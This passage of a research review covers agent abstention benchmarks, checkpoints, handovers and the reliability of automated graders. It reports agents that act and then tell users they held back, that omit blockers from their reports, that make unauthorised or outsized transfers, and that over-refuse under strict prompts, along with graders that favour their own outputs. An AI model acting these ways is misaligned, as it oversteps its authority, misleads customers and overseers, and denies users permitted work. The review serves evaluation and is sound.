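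The kind of problem affected difficulty more than when it appeared. Triggers that appeared midway through a task were not consistently harder than those in the original request. A missing tool is hard to overlook because the agent needs it to finish, but nothing prevents an agent from picking one of two conflicting opening dates and carrying on. In one conflicting-evidence task, location records put a user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is too far to walk in that time. None of the models examined detected the conflict. Some ran a checking tool that compared only the times, and accepted its passing result.

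Models that were better at performing tasks were not reliably better at declining them. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of tasks correctly performed rose from 75% to 87%, while the share correctly declined fell from 70% to 61%. The models also declined correctly no more often in tasks that involved an action, where a mistake would change something (58.5%), than in tasks that asked for a report (61.8%).

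Models with the same paired accuracy can behave quite differently.

| Model | Tasks to perform | Tasks to decline | Tasks to decline, where it passed the other version | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 39.7% |

Paired accuracy is roughly the first percentage multiplied by the third. It weights both halves equally, but a bank's customers probably make far more requests that the agent should carry out than requests it should decline. Suppose a completed request earns one point, a needless refusal earns nothing, and a failure to decline loses the bank's usual nine points. Gemini 3.1 Pro would then score higher than Opus 4.7 if fewer than about 10% of requests needed declining, and lower if more did. This estimate is rough because some of the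 failures to decline did no damage.

### Acting first and disclaiming later

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs on tasks to decline by what the agent did and what its final message told the user.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and declined | 59.9% |
| Neither held back nor declined | 19.7% |
| Held back, but did not decline in the message | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

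An agent that declines to act without telling the customer does no direct harm, but the customer may wait for a withdrawal that never happens. Kimi K2.5 declined without saying so in 37.6% of its runs.

The rarest failure, in which the agent takes an action and then denies it, is also the most dangerous, because a customer who reads "I have not closed your deposit" has no reason to check. It happened in 115 runs. Grading only the final message would have passed all of them. Checking the tool log caught 98, and the other 17 were report tasks, which were scored on the message alone. GPT-5.1 failed this way in 10.1% of its runs on action tasks it should have declined, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

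Other agents recognised a problem but carried on. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then made $500 transfers without authorisation. Three models tried to send $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. A bank testing an agent should therefore count attempted payments as well as completed ones.

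For the three triggers that appear only while the agent is working, Liu and colleagues also located the point in each log where the agent could first see the problem. The agent abstained correctly in 62.6% of 1,637 runs. It saw the problem and proceeded in 27.6%, never reached the evidence in 8.6%, and acted before it could have seen the problem in 1.2%. So in 74% of the failures, the agent had seen the reason to stop. More thorough searching could help with the 23% of failures where it never found the evidence. For the rest, the agent has to give the evidence more weight, or other software has to block the action.

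### Asking the agent to be careful

Liu and colleagues added a mild or a strong version of an instruction to three models' prompts. The mild version was one sentence that allowed the model to ask a question or decline if something was unclear or impossible. The strong version required the model to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and not to proceed if a check failed.

| Model | Paired accuracy, no added instruction | Mild | Strong |
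|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 55.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% |

(The first column differs slightly from the main results because this analysis excluded slightly different runs.)

The instructions helped the two models that acted too readily but made the already cautious Opus 4.7 worse. Under the strong version, Opus correctly declined 92.9% of the tasks it should decline, up from 79.0%, but the share of tasks it performed correctly fell from 76.1% to 56.4%. The researchers wrote the strong version knowing all eight triggers, so a company writing a policy without that knowledge would probably see smaller gains.

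### How far the results carry over

A language model generated the tasks and another checked them. Three of the researchers rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed, and outside annotators gave similar ratings to a second sample. However, nothing in the test environments changes unless the agent changes it. At a real bank, a colleague might freeze an account while the agent is working on it. Each task also ends with the agent's first final message, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent that asks a sensible question goes on to use the answer properly.

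Each model ran each task once. The margin of error on paired accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the top two models are effectively tied. Across three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16.2% of the tasks it should have declined, although its overall paired accuracy moved by only 2.5 points. A bank should repeat its most consequential tests, because an agent that correctly refuses a payment once may make it the next time.

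The software that runs the model and passes it tools also affects how often it declines. Opus 4.7 declined 79.0% of the tasks it should decline in the main test, and 92.2% in different software with a different service supplying the model.

Newer models have since replaced those at the top of the ranking. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user's reply on consequential decisions. AgentAbstain rewards this behaviour, but a supplier's description is no substitute for a paired test on the bank's own tools.

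Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at about the same time. According to Liu and colleagues, Luo's team adapted three existing tests, covering online shopping, command-line work and unanswerable questions, so that some tasks became impossible. They measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Speed matters because an agent may waste many steps, or take a harmful one, before it gives up. AgentAbstain's main score does not count delay unless the agent takes an action it should have withheld. In its successful runs where the problem appeared midway through the task, models averaged 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls after seeing the problem.

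### Checkpoints outside the model

If an agent often sees a problem and proceeds, other software can check each action before it happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a checkpoint that intercepts every tool call and looks for three kinds of gap:

- **Specification:** the call lacks a required detail, such as the destination account. The agent asks for that detail.
- **Verification:** the agent cannot confirm something it relies on, such as whether an earlier transfer went through. It makes one limited check, and hands the case to a person if that does not settle the matter.
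- **Authority:** nobody has clearly approved this particular step. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval, or hands the case over.

The people who deploy the agent decide which tools need which checks, so the agent does not have to judge how risky an action is. A program can check for missing details. A separate model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the user has approved the action.

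Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated cases in staff administration and server management. The agent should pause in 120 of these cases and has everything it needs to proceed in the other 24. They compared the checkpoint against giving no instruction and against giving a written instruction to pause. For four of the models, the table gives the share of hazardous cases blocked, followed by the share of safe cases completed.

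| Model | No instruction | Written instruction | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe cases, although the user had explicitly authorised each action. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more safe cases than before. The checkpoint gave more consistent results, but with only 24 safe cases, each one accounts for about four percentage points.

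A checkpoint can enforce only the conditions that someone has written down. If two bank records give different opening dates, a rule that requires an opening date will accept either one. The bank would need a rule that compares the records to catch the conflict. Conflicting evidence was also the hardest abstention trigger for the models in AgentAbstain.

### Handing the case to a person

A customer who wants the bank to waive a $40 fee may have a good case, but the agent has no authority to decide it. The agent should hand the case over to an employee who does. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian specify that this employee should receive an account of what the agent tried, which condition it could not meet and what remains to be decided. With only a "Request failed" message, the employee would have to start again.

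Their experiment scored whether the agent paused and gave a reason, which does not show whether a person could then finish the job. A bank can test handovers separately by having staff label which test cases need a person, then computing

handover recall = needed handovers made / cases that needed one

handover precision = needed handovers made / all handovers

Suppose 40 of 200 test requests need a person, and the agent hands over 50, including 34 of those 40. Its recall is 85% and its precision 68%. It wrongly keeps six requests and takes up staff time with 16 it could have completed. The bank should also check each handover note against the tool log. An employee who reads that the deposit is still open, when the agent has already closed it, might close a second deposit.

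### When one agent declines to another

When a coordinating agent passes work to sub-agents, a sub-agent that abstains has to return its reason, or the coordinator may turn the abstention into a false answer. If the bank's fee sub-agent returns only "no fee found" for the 2024 deposit, the coordinator might tell the customer that withdrawal is free.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, tackled this problem in an assistant for merchants at Shopify, an e-commerce company. One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The assistant's sub-agent had no filters for age or gender, so it searched for customer tags with those words, and the assistant reported there were no such customers. After the researchers retrained it, the sub-agent returned "Missing Capability" with a short explanation, and the assistant told the merchant which filters it could use instead.

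The sub-agent can also report that the request is ambiguous or lacks a necessary detail, or that the coordinator has chosen the wrong sub-agent. In the last case, the coordinator rarely needs to ask the user, because it can send the request to a different one.

To train the sub-agents, the researchers had people label about 1,200 requests and used the labels to refine the instructions for four grading models. They added abstention examples from real use to the training data only when all four graders agreed on the category. Training raised the sub-agents' share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the categories in the prompt, without retraining, raised it only to 70.5%.

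Nearly all the improvement came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers. The graders judged that about 24% of its requests called for abstention, compared with below 2% for the sub-agent that answers questions about sales and performance. The second sub-agent's accuracy did not improve. A company should therefore check how often each sub-agent ought to abstain before retraining it.

In a separate evaluation of 2,000 real requests from June 2026, experts judged 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% for the existing system. When the new sub-agents abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have. These sub-agents wrote database queries and did not make payments, so the results do not show how well the method prevents harmful actions.

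### Obstacles the agent does not mention

An agent can also run into an obstacle, finish what it can and leave the obstacle out of its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, its two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model can get better at avoiding improper actions while getting worse at reporting obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

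Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A company that runs the same models in its own software may have to write such instructions itself.

The bank could plant an obstacle that the agent is certain to meet. For example, it could ask the agent to compare a customer's deposit with the terms in a signed application form, then remove the form. The agent can still describe the deposit from the account record, but it has to mention that it could not find the form. The score is

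obstacle reporting rate = final messages that name the obstacle / runs in which the agent met it

The second number comes from the tool log, which records whether the agent tried to open the missing form. If it tried in 40 of 50 runs and mentioned the problem in 30 of those 40, it reported the problem in 75% of the runs where it encountered it. In the other ten runs it never looked for the form, so any claim to have compared the two documents would be false.

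## How far automated graders can be trusted

A tool log can show that an agent closed a deposit, but not whether a paragraph about fees follows from the policy. Most of the studies described so far used a grader, usually another language model, to make that judgment, so their published error rates include any mistakes the grader made.

### What a grader receives and returns

The grader's prompt contains the question, the agent's answer and the grading rules. Some tests add the source passages or a reference answer. The grader returns a label, sometimes with a reason. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the main grader received the reference answer with up to five accepted alternatives and returned one of three letters to mark the answer correct, wrong or not attempted.

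Including the source text in a grader's prompt can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three graders whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The graders scored 57% to 59% without the source text and 78% to 80% with it.

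In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its passages did not contain the answer. A grader that saw only this reply approved it all three times. When the grader also saw the passages, it identified a price per square foot in them. If a bank grades abstentions without showing the grader its policy, the grader will approve needless refusals in the same way.

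The grader doesn't need the whole source. With only the most relevant 11%, it kept 98% of its error detection. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed most of the precision gained from the article. For the bank, "$40" is a useful reference answer, but a sample letter to a customer may not be.

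### Checking the grader against experts

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five graders look for hallucinations in answers about dental hygiene. On the same 200 answers, one grader flagged 3.5% and another over 20%. With no expert labels, the researchers could not tell whether the stricter grader was finding real errors or raising false alarms.

To find out, experts label a set of answers without seeing the grader's labels. The tester then computes

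sensitivity = unsupported answers that the grader flags / all unsupported answers

specificity = supported answers that the grader passes / all supported answers

Suppose the bank's experts label 200 answers.

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsupported | 32 | 8 |
| Experts: supported | 8 | 152 |

Sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 95%, and the grader agrees with the experts on 92% of answers. But a grader that passed everything would still agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

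kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose experts and an automated grader each call 20% of answers unsupported, and they agree on 92% of answers overall. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.75. A grader that passes everything would get a kappa of zero. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. The grader in this example flags 80% of the unsupported answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the supported ones (its specificity). If only 5% of answers were unsupported, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a kappa of 0.55, so testers should report sensitivity and specificity along with kappa.

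Automated and human graders can give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a policy assistant for students from 0 to 2. Their average groundedness scores were 1.67 and 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave a higher average than the human raters (1.44 against 1.24), and kappa was 0.14. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate screens ground their claims in what they observed, found much closer agreement between other automated graders and people, at 88% to 92% with kappas above 0.8.

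### Correcting the error rate

The share of answers that a grader flags includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the bank's grader flags 100 of 1,000 new answers, the estimated share of unsupported answers is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 6.7%. Roughly 47 of the 100 flags are false alarms, and the grader misses about 13 of the 67 unsupported answers.

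The estimate becomes unstable when errors are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. The table holds sensitivity at 80% and varies specificity by two percentage points in either direction.

| Observed rate | Specificity 93% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 6% | Below zero | 1.3% | 3.9% |

The bank can't measure specificity that finely with 160 supported answers, since 152 passes out of 160 are consistent with anything from about 90% to 97%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

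√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n graded answers, r is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of supported and unsupported answers that the experts labelled. For the bank, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points either way. Grading a million answers instead of 1,000 would reduce it only to 4.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels.

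If the experts had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, the margin would have been about 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues found that a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth using to estimate the true rate only when that rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% each, the range widens to between 6% and 94%, and below about 85% the grader isn't worth using at any true rate. A bank whose agent rarely errs may therefore get a better estimate from its experts alone, and use the grader to find answers that need attention.

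The correction can also mislead when a tester compares two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored about 12 points lower than Qwen on the raw labels from two graders. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 22 to 33 points, because the graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. If the bank changes the model behind its agent, its experts should label some of the new model's answers before anyone reuses the old correction.

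### What sways a grader

Graders tend to favour their own answers, even on criteria that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass failed code if it had written the code itself as if an unrelated model had. It still judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so its overall accuracy did not reveal this bias. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

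Graders also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four older families of open models chose between pairs of answers. Each family's grader chose its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other graders did. The study compared different graders on the same family's answers because a single grader's preference for its own family could simply mean that those answers were better.

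Confident wording affected recent graders less than one might expect. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers in which the wrong one had a superficial advantage. The table shows how often each model still chose the right answer.

| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording, against a hedged right answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
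| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Invented citations, with a warning to the grader | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

Some of these failures may have happened because the questions were hard, not because of the added material. Even so, invented citations hurt grading far more than tone did, and a warning in the prompt reversed much of the harm with almost no downside. An agent that answers from documents cites something in nearly every reply, so its grader needs both the warning and the cited text.

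Automated graders can be misled even when they have tools to check an agent's work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a grader checked a database and confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows, but then marked the run as failed because a false note attributed to an expert had reported a problem.

### Abstentions that graders misread

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that a grader matched human labels on 99% of a sample. In the one disagreement, the grader labelled a wrong, off-topic answer containing the words "I don't know" as a refusal.

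Graders can also miss abstentions. One of the three graders that Kirichenko and colleagues tried for AbstentionBench detected only 75% of them. If an agent declined to answer 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, that grader would count about 60 abstentions.

A simple program makes similar mistakes. As a cross-check, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* used a rule that looks for phrases such as "not sure" or "cannot answer" in the first sentence. That is reasonable for short factual questions, but at the bank it would miss the abstention "The policy does not cover deposits opened before March 2026" and wrongly count "I'm not sure which branch you use, but the fee is $40" as one.

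Partial answers need a label for each part, as in Mohammadi's test. Hedged answers need their own validation examples, because *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model graders marked answers down for expressing uncertainty and people did not.

### Specialist fields

Automated graders agree with experts more on narrow questions than on matters of judgement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting data, but 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports.

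Harmful omissions are even harder to detect. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three graders on identifying incomplete answers to patients' questions. The graders' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Even using the graders, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. A grader with extra biomedical training did no better than the others.

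When clinician and grader both labeled an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader's was a missing warning about pre-eclampsia. Validation should therefore compare reasons as well as labels.

The evidence from law is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), automatic marks for a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the expert committee's. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement with one expert, on only 30 documents.

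### Detectors on disputed cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 human-labelled summaries, mostly ones on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed. The best detector's balanced accuracy was 58% on these hard cases, and would be higher on ordinary ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later left out the borderline summaries, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 69% on the rest. Showing it human labels for nine other summaries of the same article raised its score to 84%. A bank can copy this method easily because its customers often ask about the same few policies.

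Hallucination detectors score much higher on artificial errors than on natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), all five detectors had an F1 score above 0.8 on HaluEval, a set with hallucinations that ChatGPT was prompted to write. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct.) On naturally occurring errors in document-based answers, they scored below 0.7, and long documents lowered the scores further. *PARALLAX* (2026) suggests this is because a detector could score well on HaluEval without checking any facts. A signal based only on surface wording separated the set's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.98. The bank should choose its detector using real mistakes by its own agent.

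### Errors in the expert labels

Expert labels are also imperfect. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking tests and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a small checker called MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. If experts wrongly pass an answer that a grader rightly flags, the grader's measured specificity falls.

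Some disagreements come from unclear rules. FaithBench has a "benign" label for statements that the source does not support but that readers would accept from general knowledge, much like the bank's correct but unsupported "$15". Counting benign and questionable cases as hallucinations raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 49% to 84% and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The bank has to decide how to label such answers before its experts begin. Bao and colleagues found that, even with definitions, annotators sometimes agreed no more than expected by chance until they discussed their labels.

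Reviewers can correct old labels, but seeing a model's judgment first may influence them. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined cases where two models agreed with each other but not with the original label. The reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. However, they had read the models' explanations first, and the models' labels counted as votes when the reviewers could not agree. Reviewers should record their own label before seeing the grader's.

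### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Works best on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dedicated checker | Little computing | Claims worded much like the source | Paraphrase and reasoning over several steps |
| Panel of graders | One model run per grader | Reducing own-family preference | Errors the graders share |
| Program that reads a log | Writing the rule | Actions, dates, sums and document versions | Cannot judge open-ended wording |
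| Expert review | Minutes of skilled time per answer | Judgement, and measuring the other methods | Slow, and experts disagree |

Kumar and colleagues' small checker, when given the source, found 92.7% of the errors in grounded text, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It performed close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase heavily. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck lagged on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

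Panels of graders cost more than single graders and are not always more accurate. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, having Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro label 200 answers cost about $150, or nearly 40 cents per label. Majority votes on FaithBench reached 80% to 81%, below the best single grader's 84%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

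Where a log records the outcome, such as an attempted payment, a program should read it, as in AgentAbstain.

Experts can then concentrate on what is left, perhaps starting with answers on which two graders disagree. Graders can share a mistake, so the experts also need a random sample of the answers that passed. Suppose they review all 100 answers that the bank's grader flagged and a random 200 of the 900 it passed. They confirm 53 of the flags and find three unsupported answers among the 200, which suggests 13 or 14 among the 900. The estimated error rate is again about 6.7%, but the range for these 1,000 answers is now roughly 6% to 9%. At the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues' annotators needed, one reviewer could do this in 20 hours.

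## Measured errors and legal duties in law, medicine and finance

A bank can spend four minutes of expert time per answer when it checks a sample of its agent's replies. A lawyer has to check every authority in every filing, because a single invented case can bring a fine. Courts also publish their decisions, so there is more public evidence about such errors in law than in medicine or finance.

### Legal research tools

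Some legal publishers promised that retrieval-augmented generation would remove hallucinations from their research tools. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of these products, fixing their method before seeing results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated more often.

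Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, so roughly one in five of its complete answers was a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an answer without a supporting source more than 60% of the time, so over 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations.

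In one error, the Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that makes deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a late claim. No such paragraph exists, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the deadlines in a related rule were not jurisdictional.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the same research group, explains why retrieval helps less in law than one might expect. Many legal questions can't be answered from a single document, because the law develops through a series of decisions. A retrieved decision may also come from the wrong jurisdiction, or a later court may have overruled it. The tools also tended to accept false assumptions in the question.

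Most vendors have since stopped promising hallucination-free results, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the 17% to 33% range in the present tense, citing the 2025 journal version of the study, but the tests date from 2024 and provide little evidence about the current products.

Later work has focused on subtler errors than invented cases. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* took excerpts from legal briefs, planted errors modelled on those in real filings, and asked AI systems to find them. The best system reliably caught cases that did not exist and cases with the wrong name, but struggled with misquotations, wrong page references and real cases that the brief misrepresented. A firm that runs an automatic citation check can therefore catch invented cases, the most embarrassing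 error, and still miss many of the others.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that testers should ask whether the law licenses each important claim. The cited authority must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current on the relevant date, have the legal status the system gives it, and support the claim. A general citation check is most likely to miss an error in legal status. For example, an agent may quote a dissenting judge's opinion word for word even though the court decided the other way. A bank has the same problem if its agent cites a branch manager's email as though it were policy.

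The scheme also accepts different responses depending on what the authority supports: the system may answer, narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. The support for the scheme is mainly argument and a small pilot, which don't yet show how often today's tools fail these tests.

### Whole pieces of legal work

A lawyer's agent often has to produce a document rather than answer a question. Harvey, a legal AI company, released a test of such work in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks made up of an instruction, a client's files and a work product for a lawyer to review. LawNext (2026) recounts an example in which the agent reviews the papers for a fictional $458 million takeover. It has to find every clause in eight major contracts that a change of ownership would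 trigger, and ignore irrelevant documents. Experts split the ideal result into pass-or-fail criteria covering facts, conclusions, citations, deadlines and sums of money.

Harvey is a vendor, so tests run by other organisations are stronger evidence. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Two language models grade each piece of work, which passes only if it meets every criterion.

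| Model | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 94.6% |

The two columns are compatible. If a task had 35 criteria and failures were independent, an agent that met 96.3% of them would pass about 27% of tasks. A partner who will read the whole memo anyway may accept one missing point in 27. If the memo goes to a client without review, the client needs the stricter measure, which is the share of tasks where the agent meets every criterion. With 120 tasks, the leading score has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

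Factual recall was a poor predictor of performance on this kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, passed 5% of the tasks. A missing deadline or a formatting fault also fails a task, so the 95% failure rate does not show how often the model invented things.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies mistakes in the test itself. Before this version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. Each one would have made its task impossible to pass, so they may have affected as many as 17 of the 120 tasks.

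Another gap in a list of criteria is that it covers what a good document must contain but can't cover everything an agent might make up. A memo could meet all 35 criteria and also describe a contract that isn't in the files. In July, Artificial Analysis introduced its own version of the test, LAB-AA, with 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). In version 1.1, a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, according to DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一*. There is no such rule in Vals AI's notes on its own version 1.1, so the two sets of scores measure different things even though they share a name and a version number.

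The rule's effect depends on what counts as material. In a reply about deposit fees, an invented fee is certainly material, but an invented branch closing time might not be. A company that copies the rule should define "material" in writing before it starts grading.

### Invented authorities in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases instead of withdrawing them.

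Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. It includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated content, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Because the database counts decisions and omits invented citations that no court noticed, the number of filings with invented authorities must be higher.

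By 23 November 2026, the database held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". He has a point, since courts decide millions of cases, but the count cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

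The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and tools, but part of it may come from delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill (2026), a vendor that downloaded the database, reported 2,184 cases as of 10 October. The total grew by 150 over the next six weeks, but the whole fourth quarter had only 117 cases. At least 33 of the new entries must belong to earlier quarters, so the counts for the third and fourth quarters will probably keep growing. The kind of error may also be changing. Courts can easily spot a case that does not exist, but a real case that a lawyer has misdescribed is harder to notice and may never enter the database.

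Counts from different trackers are not comparable. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, which involved no invented authority, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 cases for the United Kingdom, including suspected ones.

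### Medical questions with a detail missing

Doctors often have to decide with part of the history missing. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether language models notice. They took multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam and from a private set of clinical cases, and prepared four versions of each:

| | All details present | Key details removed |
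|---|---|---|
| **No option to abstain** | Original question | Model has to guess |
| **Option to abstain** | Model should usually answer | Model should usually abstain |

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty by the size of its conformal prediction set, the list of answers not ruled out at the 90% level.

Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the details did, and doing both produced the most abstention. Bigger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and worked examples or instructions to reason step by step made almost no difference. Letting Qwen models think before answering slightly reduced abstention, consistent with earlier findings by Kirichenko and colleagues.

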